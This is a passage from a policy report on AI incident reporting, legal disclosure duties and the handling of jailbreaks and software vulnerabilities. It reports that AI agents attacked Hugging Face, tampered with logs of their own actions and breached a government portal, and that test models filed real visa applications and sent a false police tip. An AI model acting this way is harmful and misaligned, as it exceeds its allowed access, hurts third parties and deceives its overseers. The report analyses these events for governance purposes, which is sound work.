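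Depending on the exact dates, Australia learned of the event 72 to 101 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, agreed that the company should have been much faster. He said its review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI software selected material for people to examine.

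In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one model, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, used the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had remained secure. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government.

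Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would probably have made Australia's warning come sooner. It would not have helped the Philadelphia police much, because Anthropic did not yet know about the tip. To make companies discover incidents sooner, regulators would have to require them to monitor their agents and search the records promptly. American recall law has the same limitation, since a carmaker's five-day deadline starts only when it decides that a defect exists.

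Anthropic had no security reason to keep the visa applications or the police tip secret. An attacker could not learn how to break into anything from either account, and other developers can use both to check whether their own practice environments could lead a model to a live website.

### Legal duties to report

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained in September that no US federal law generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older laws apply to some cases. For example, all 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice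 to show that they comply with the EU rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer outside an evaluation | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
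| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's after amendments | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
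| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | First report in 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |

New York's legislators originally wanted a broader rule that would have made companies report incidents with only the potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press. Governor Kathy Hochul signed their bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

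### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The attack killed and injured nobody, and no one reported damage on the scale of a catastrophe. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

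SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No one has to be harmed first. But the law exempts evaluations, and the agents were being evaluated, as KQED explained.

The exception may not apply, because it covers evaluations designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. The agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that the tampering was reportable deception, but would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

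Legislators amended the bill to limit certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and protected the confidentiality of summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Large developers must send these summaries to the state regularly, according to O'Melveny. They therefore have to assess the chance that a model will escape oversight inside the company, but may not have to tell the state if one does.

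*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. On 22 August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. In the passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI did not say whom developers should tell if they found such conduct.

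Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, according to Goodwin (2025). A victim could therefore report an attack before the developer noticed it, although Hugging Face could not have said whose agents were responsible.

The EU rules had more effect in this case. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. But the rules did not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

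### What investors hear

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a separate duty to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposed adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events.

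Private companies do not normally make such filings, and Anthropic did not file to sell shares to the public until October 2026. Strauss and colleagues therefore also wanted to bring large private companies back under public reporting rules.

Filings to investors would be a poor substitute for safety reports even if every company complied. The Medicare breach may have mattered little to OpenAI's finances, but the Australian government needed to know about it.

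### New demands in October

After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI developers report incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. According to Hoefer, at its first formal meeting it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report to the government.

The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies defined a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the measures its operator uses to limit or oversee it. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It excludes cases where an outsider's instructions are the main cause of the agent's behaviour.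 The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition, though it fell below California's threshold.

A control incident is caused by an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is any attack or breach that targets a computer system or its information. The Hugging Face attack was both, so OpenAI had reason to investigate it as a safety failure while Hugging Face was repairing a security breach.

The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They set up channels for companies to tell them about both control incidents and near misses. Under the voluntary practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. If OpenAI had followed these practices in May, it would have had to investigate the unauthorised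 messages and internet access before continuing.

Other governments also wanted faster warnings. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set one.

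Lehane's promise lets OpenAI decide when it is confident enough. He said that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to hear at once, which is a fair reason for caution. But companies can send an early warning and follow it with a thorough analysis. Air accident investigators publish a preliminary report within 30 days and the full explanation later, and the EU code also asks for a first report followed by updates. A short warning on the day of discovery would have let Australian officials begin checking their portal while OpenAI continued its review.

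### GovAI's recommendations and Carnegie's assessment

In its September brief, GovAI made seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell reliably whose agent was responsible.
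5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The 2026 cases support most of this list. Covering evaluations and near misses would remove the two main obstacles to requiring a report of the Hugging Face attack. Reliable attribution would have spared Hugging Face five days of not knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had the records from June.

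Legislators would still have to decide what counts as a near miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not, and acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. Taken literally, their definition could include thousands of failed attempts by AI agents to open a blocked web page. The federal agencies require a foreseeable or imminent risk, which is narrower, but companies would still need examples to apply that standard consistently.

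METR also called for independent investigations in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, got out of test environments or faked results. METR had spent six days at OpenAI and answered important questions about what the agents did, but a company that invites investigators can also limit what they examine.

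Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged California's law more favourably. In *Trust but Verify*, they called SB 53 a critical first step. They wrote that legislators risk entrenching bad policies if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators need by letting companies design their own precautions and giving the government ways to check them.

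The Carnegie writers thought California would have to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports by urgency. In the Hugging Face case, the duty to report incidents did not apply, so officials learned only what was disclosed voluntarily. A less forthcoming company could have withheld that information.

A national database of AI incident reports could show which failures recur across companies. No central database existed in December 2025, but several organisations supported creating one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

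### Reasons to wait or withhold

Companies that report quickly will sometimes be wrong. According to Forlini, Hugging Face had to clarify that its attackers had used an unsecured program run by a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' purpose also needed correction.

Regulators could receive too many reports to read. Suppose monitoring software flags 1,000 events a month and ten of them are real incidents. If companies have to report every flag immediately, regulators will receive 99 false alarms for each real incident. If companies check first, regulators will receive only ten reports, but some will arrive late.

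This is a better argument against immediate public announcements than against private warnings. A portal's owner can check its records after hearing of a possible break-in, and may need to do so before routinely deleting them. If the warning turns out to be false, the public doesn't need to hear about it.

Liability is a harder problem, because a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer pointed out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to the people trying to prevent the next incident. A company therefore has a reason to investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

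American pilots get a waiver from penalties when they report certain mistakes, but it does not cover accidents or crimes. If an AI developer received broader protection, a company attacked by the developer's AI agents might be unable to recover its losses. Legislators could instead bar plaintiffs from using the developer's incident report as evidence but let them sue on other evidence. US law already treats the NTSB's accident reports this way in civil suits for damages.

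A full technical account of an attack could also help a criminal with access to similar agents reproduce it. Hugging Face reduced this danger by closing the flaws before it described them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends getting timely and usable information "to the right sets of actors". That rule makes sense for an unrepaired flaw, which a developer can describe privately to those who can fix it.

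The danger of imitation does not justify withholding the date of an incident, the number of agents involved or the general kind of control that failed. It also does not explain the delay over the Medicare portal, since OpenAI could have told the portal's owner in August without publishing anything.

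## AI safety findings: what is published and what is held back

AI developers and outside researchers find many dangers in AI models before anyone is harmed. The models now also find flaws in other companies' software. How much of a discovery is safe to publish depends on who could misuse the details and how soon someone can fix the problem.

### Four kinds of finding

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block some of the requests and answers that get through. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do things like break into computers or make a biological weapon. Evidence of misaligned behaviour shows a model acting against the intentions of its developer or users, as OpenAI's agents did when they tampered with logs. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* treats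 ordinary bugs that a model finds in other companies' programs like bugs found by human researchers.

The repair times in this table are rough estimates.

| Finding | Who could misuse the details | Who could repair the problem | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Anyone who can use the model | Its developer, and other developers if the method works on their models | Perhaps days on the developer's own servers; nobody can recall downloaded copies |
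| Dangerous capability | Someone looking for help with an attack | The developer, by limiting access; outsiders, by preparing defences | Hours to limit access; months or years for safer software or new vaccines |
| Misaligned behaviour | Few people, though someone might try to provoke it | The developer, and others who train models in similar ways | Days to add monitoring; longer to change the training, especially if the cause is unknown |
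| Bug in ordinary software | Anyone who can reach the software | The maker, then every owner who installs the fix | Hours for some websites; years for some industrial plants |

A developer can report that a model gave useful advice about a weapon and withhold the advice itself. The report might encourage someone to try the model, but it also warns officials and customers that the safeguards matter.

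Test questions need protection for another reason, which is that a later model may be trained on them. That model may then score well without having the ability the test measures, or badly because it has learned to recognise the test. Withholding the questions keeps the test useful, much as withholding cockpit recordings keeps pilots talking freely.

Evidence of misaligned behaviour is the easiest kind of safety finding to publish because it usually gives an attacker little help, as with Anthropic's account of the visa applications. A developer may still want to withhold the exact wording of a test, but that doesn't justify hiding what the model did.

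### Redactions in system cards and risk reports

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which resemble safety cases.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must keep the full text for five years.

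Like the label for Sensitive Security Information, this rule covers both commercial and security interests, but it requires the developer to say which one applies. The law does not require an outsider to compare the redacted version with the original, so a developer could cite public safety to remove an embarrassing passage with little risk of discovery.

The EU code of practice gives officials more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign it send the EU AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. Companies need not publish one if the model is at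 least about as safe as an earlier one. The Common Criteria rules for security products are stricter about accuracy, because they require the public summary to represent the original faithfully.

In 2026, outsiders saw the full text of some redacted reports. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy that February to require regular risk reports, which it may redact before publication. In some circumstances, outside reviewers must receive a full or lightly redacted copy and publish their assessment. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that a model might sabotage its assigned work, including the 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

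METR and Redwood's notes on OpenAI's redactions to their Hugging Face report are more useful than blacked-out lines alone, because readers learn whether the missing text matters.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Software makers commonly have a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but AI companies are less consistent about providing one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of the vendors had none. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its software vulnerability policy and asks people to report them elsewhere.

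According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the companies choose who may take part, and participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's express consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

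In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of dangerous requests). He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Confidentiality agreements have a sound purpose, since criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Once it is blocked, secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but be free to describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let researchers report their findings to governments and to other affected developers.

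Anthropic already offers similar terms for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure. An alleged jailbreak had reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic may also have good reason to be more cautious about biological weapons, but that would not explain why researchers need its consent even to mention that they found a jailbreak it has since fixed.

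Both writers would benefit from easier reporting. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But the restrictive terms they quote come from the companies' own rules.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be true, because blocking a known jailbreak method does not remove the weakness behind it. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A developer could therefore fix each reported jailbreak within days and still have many left.

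Developers also grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better. The two writers want developers to publish the criteria and let researchers appeal a grade to an independent expert. A developer can publish criteria in general terms without revealing any jailbreak.

### FLARE-AI and flaws that affect several developers

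Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the developer, but the same jailbreak may work on models from several developers. Suppose it works on models from five developers, each of which has a 90% chance of fixing it within 30 days. If their chances are independent, there is only a 59% chance that all five will finish in time. A researcher who publishes on day 30 therefore has a 41% chance of exposing the users of at least one developer, but waiting for the slowest developer lets it decide when everyone else learns of the flaw.

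*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for shared reporting systems and better protection for outside researchers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommended that coordination centres send reports to every affected developer, because a failure found in one model may occur in others.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, then compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found five problems:

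- Researchers often do not know which channels exist, or what will happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems let them stay anonymous.
- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently.
- The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, yet many omit details that developers need, such as whether the reporter used the model through a website or another company's product.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on to everyone affected. The researchers found little evidence that developers share them with competitors.
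- Few systems explain what to do when the evidence is itself illegal to possess, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The team built FLARE-AI, a free reporting form with public source code, to address these problems. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. The same form can therefore handle both hazards and vulnerabilities, which safety and security engineers usually report separately.

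A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields on the FLARE-AI form, six of which are compulsory. The form produces a report that computers can sort automatically. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally, so a thief cannot steal a collection of unrepaired flaws from it. But sending one report to many recipients creates more copies that could leak.

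Evidence that the form works is limited so far. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing terms and missing "unknown" options that the researchers pointed out. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a flaw to five developers at once, but it can't make them agree on a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would get them to agree. It would warn all affected developers and relevant government bodies together, set a limited period of secrecy and publish how long each developer took to fix its models. They modelled it on the CERT Coordination Center, which already receives reports through FLARE-AI.

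### Whether software rules suit AI research

In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned against assuming that disclosure rules made for software would also suit AI research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* sets out their method for judging whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They considered whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, whether defenders could find an adequate protection, and how hard that protection would be to spread.

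Publishing a software vulnerability often favours defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing AI research does not necessarily favour defenders. For example, if someone publishes a better way to generate convincing lies, no company can send out a patch that stops readers from believing them.

Developments since then support part of this argument. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot take the copies back or force their owners to install better safeguards. A new vaccine or a change in how banks identify customers also takes much longer than a software update.

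The argument is weaker for jailbreaks of models that run on a developer's own servers. These jailbreaks can be easier to fix than flaws in ordinary software, because a new filter protects all of the models at once and users do not have to install anything. The rules for software therefore suit some AI findings well, if the developer accepts reports and acts on them.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, extend the case against security through obscurity to AI. They argue that publishing a flaw teaches other designers to avoid it. But they don't want every detail published, and note that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages. Their position is compatible with Shevlane and Dafoe's warning, which matters most where no repair is possible.

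*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) applies safety engineering to the release of AI systems rather than the release of safety findings. Safety engineers judge a whole system in use, since an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Paris and Rismani judge openness the same way, by whether people can actually benefit from what a developer releases.

Their fictional example is an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its training data and a licence that lets anyone modify it. The speakers may not benefit if they can't afford the computers or don't know that they are allowed to change the model. Paris and Rismani draw five lessons from system safety:

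1. Assess openness for the intended users and their circumstances.
2. Look for legal, economic and social obstacles.
3. Check whether users understand openness in the same way as the developers.
4. Consider early on which other organisations control parts of the system.
5. Keep checking after release, because openness can decline over time.

The paper tests these lessons only on the invented case. But they also apply to safety findings, since a developer does not warn a hospital by publishing a 200-page system card if the hospital's staff cannot tell which passages concern their use of the model.

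### The end of the 90-day window

Shevlane and Dafoe assumed in their comparison that software makers could usually fix a flaw before many attackers used it. In November 2026, two organisations that search for vulnerabilities announced shorter disclosure windows because AI had made such timely fixes less likely.

Since 2021, Google's Project Zero has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the details. In July 2025, it also began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it to the maker. These notices would name the maker and product and give the deadline, but would include no technical details (Willis, 2025).

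Project Zero no longer allows an extra 30 days and will publish bugs after 90 days whether or not they have been fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out a different schedule for the flaws Anthropic reports.

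| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 |
| Delay after a fix before publishing details | None beyond the fixed date | 30 days, down from 45 |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | Separate Google policy | 7 days |
| Flaws that take longer to fix | Occasional extra time for hardware | Timeline agreed with the maker for critical infrastructure and changes to technical standards |

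Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason, since an attacker may use another AI model to find the same flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds that attackers can now use a patch to work out the flaw almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another month gives users a false sense of security. Anthropic still keeps a 30-day delay, which makes sense only if some attackers cannot yet do this so quickly.

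Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. Over three months, their chance of finding it is about 3%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to about 49%, so a long secret period can become dangerous. Shortening the period to one month lowers the chance to 20%, but this helps only if the maker fixes the flaw faster. If the maker still needs two months, publishing after one gives every attacker the details a month before the fix is ready.

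Some evidence suggests that rediscovery has become common. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same vulnerabilities to the project's security mailing list. Anthropic says it sees a rising rate of rediscovery, but its announcement gives no figure. Duplicate reports also reflect only what researchers find, because attackers do not announce their discoveries.

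The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Project Zero argues that severe flaws should have the same deadline as others because, although they do more damage, they are no easier for attackers to find. Publishing a severe flaw before there is a fix also does more harm, so severity does not by itself favour a shorter window. However, Anthropic's approach has the practical advantage of giving maintainers a reason to repair the worst flaws first.

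Anthropic makes an exception for critical infrastructure because many plants install patches slowly. Project Zero has no such exception, though it has occasionally allowed extra time for hardware, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic has also let some serious flaws go unpublished past its old 90-day deadline, and has now given their maintainers another 30 days.

### Objections from maintainers and makers

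Many widely used programs depend on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that monthly reports and enquiries to its security inbox had risen from about nine to about 70. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program cURL, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because of poor AI-generated reports. The reports have since improved, but maintainers still receive more than they can handle.

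The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken no more than 30 days to fix each flaw that Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. This suggests that the 30-day deadline is realistic for clear, well-tested reports. But the evidence covers only Project Zero's reports, and maintainers may have put other work aside to fix those flaws in time.

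Commercial makers had also warned Project Zero that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or to stop trying if they could not meet it. They feared that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws while they were still learning to work faster. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change until 2028, which addresses the last concern better than the others.

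People who find vulnerabilities can reduce the burden on maintainers by doing more of the repair. Anthropic promises to include a patch or temporary protection with each report where possible, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, which helps open-source projects find and fix vulnerabilities, researchers ask maintainers what help they need before starting work.

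Several groups also pool their findings. Members of Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, share vulnerabilities privately and receive repaired versions of programs before public disclosure. This protects members sooner, but everyone else keeps using the vulnerable version in the meantime.

### OpenAI's five stages

A flaw in software that thousands of products use creates the same difficulty as a jailbreak that works on several models, because many organisations have to act before publication. After a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, OpenAI proposed a plan for such cases. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes its five stages:

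1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and prepare a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get an early warning. A company that hosts websites, for example, can test a temporary protection.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, the maintainers warn more distributors, service providers and operators.
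5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The maintainers decide who gets an early warning by considering whether an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only the information its work requires, which may range from signs of an attack to a working exploit.

Each additional recipient of a warning increases the risk of a leak. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. The plan therefore calls for reconsidering the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or a public patch reveals it. OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

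The PHP case also shows why rediscovery is a concern. The security company Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. But the response took two months, so a 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the disclosure window should be.

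## What the cases share and where they differ

The table covers one episode from each of the ten cases. Some entries are judgements, especially those on whether attackers could have found the information themselves.

| Case | What was withheld, and from whom | How fast a fix could spread | Could attackers find it alone? | Who could check the secret version | What forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
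| Air transport security | Cancelled air marshal missions, from the public | Within a day | Probably only through a leak | TSA and congressional committees | An employee told a reporter |
| Chemical plants | Worst-case release analyses, from online readers | Years, if a plant needs rebuilding | Yes, with skill and effort | EPA, local planners, reading-room visitors | A 1990 law, which Congress later restricted |
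| Industrial controllers | Weak designs, from many plant owners | Often two to three years or more | Yes | Makers and government testers | Researchers published without waiting |
| Triton | The first shutdown, from other plants | Minutes to turn a key, months for new software | One group already had | The plant, Schneider, investigators | An investigator's talk |
| Cars | The Jeep's open port, from owners | Two days through the phone network, two years car by car | Yes, after months of work | The carmaker and its supplier | A magazine article |
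| Pacemakers | Weaknesses in implants and monitors, from doctors and patients | Remotely for monitors, at a clinic for pacemakers | Yes, with skill | Assessors hired by the maker, later the FDA | An investor's report |
| Voting machines | A report on Georgia's devices, from the public and at first the maker | Months of certification, then a wait for a gap between elections | Yes, with a stolen copy | Two experts, the court, the state's lawyers | A court order |
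| Confidential reporting | United's 1974 warning, from other airlines' pilots | Days, by a notice to pilots | No attacker involved | United | A fatal crash |
| AI incidents | The Medicare portal breach, from the Australian government | Not known | An AI agent already had | OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
| AI safety findings | Jailbreaks, from the public and often other developers | Days on a developer's servers, never for every downloaded copy | Yes, in many cases | The developer, and researchers bound to secrecy | Usually nothing |

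Only the chemical analyses became available under a law passed in advance. Most of the other disclosures depended on a leak, a lawsuit, a crash or one person's decision to speak. The sample favours disclosure because it leaves out secrets that nobody ever revealed, some of which may have prevented attacks. The table therefore shows how secrecy ends but can't be used to estimate how often it works.

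Repair times also vary within a single case. Petro Rabigh's engineers could have turned a key in June 2017, a year before Schneider had corrected software ready. Anyone who argues for silence because a patch is years away should first check whether owners could do something simpler in the meantime.

### Swire's two questions

Computer specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain when each is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asked how much a disclosure would help attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders. Each answer can be high or low, which gives four situations:

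- **Open Source:** attackers learn little and defenders gain a lot, as when cryptographers publish a well-designed cipher.
- **Military:** attackers learn a lot and defenders gain little, as with the schedules of air marshals.
- **Information Sharing:** both would gain a lot, so defenders exchange the information in a closed group such as an ISAC.
- **Public Domain:** neither gains much, as with the general principles of guarding a plant.

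Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks these effects without giving numbers. Two people can therefore put the same document in different boxes, as Texas officials and residents did with the chemical inventories, but using the model still requires them to state whether they disagree about attackers or about defenders.

Swire gave part of the answer in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it if they saw him fall or heard about it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers have only one attempt, learn little from it and cannot tell others. Mass-market software meets none of these conditions, because attackers can try repeatedly and post what they find.

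A pacemaker monitor bought for $35 does not meet these conditions either. A nuclear plant comes closer, since nobody can buy one to practise on. But the Triton intruders ran their programs several times inside a working plant, so fences and guards do not guarantee that an attack will be the attacker's first attempt.

The hacker Dave Aitel objected to a draft of Swire's article because it denied any necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004) wrote that people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone hacked them today. If so, defenders will often underestimate how much attackers have already learned. Swire thought that advocates of openness assume outsiders already know everything relevant. Shostack + Friends Blog disagreed, and distinguished a public market for such knowledge, a restricted one that includes ISACs, and an underground one. Attackers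 in the underground market may trade a flaw that customers have never heard of.

### A game between good and bad hackers

In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (October 2026), Park and Park used game theory to test one argument against obscurity, that it lets attackers find flaws before defenders do. The players are good hackers, who report flaws, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them. They choose between open systems, which cost nothing to examine, and closed ones, which cost something. In the paper, a company can make its system more open by publishing the design, promising not to sue researchers, or paying for their reports.

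Each hacker chooses one system, and whoever finds a flaw first wins a reward. A hacker's chance of winning is his weight, which rises with skill, divided by the total weight of everyone examining that system. Park and Park look for an equilibrium, in which no hacker could do better by being the only one to switch systems.

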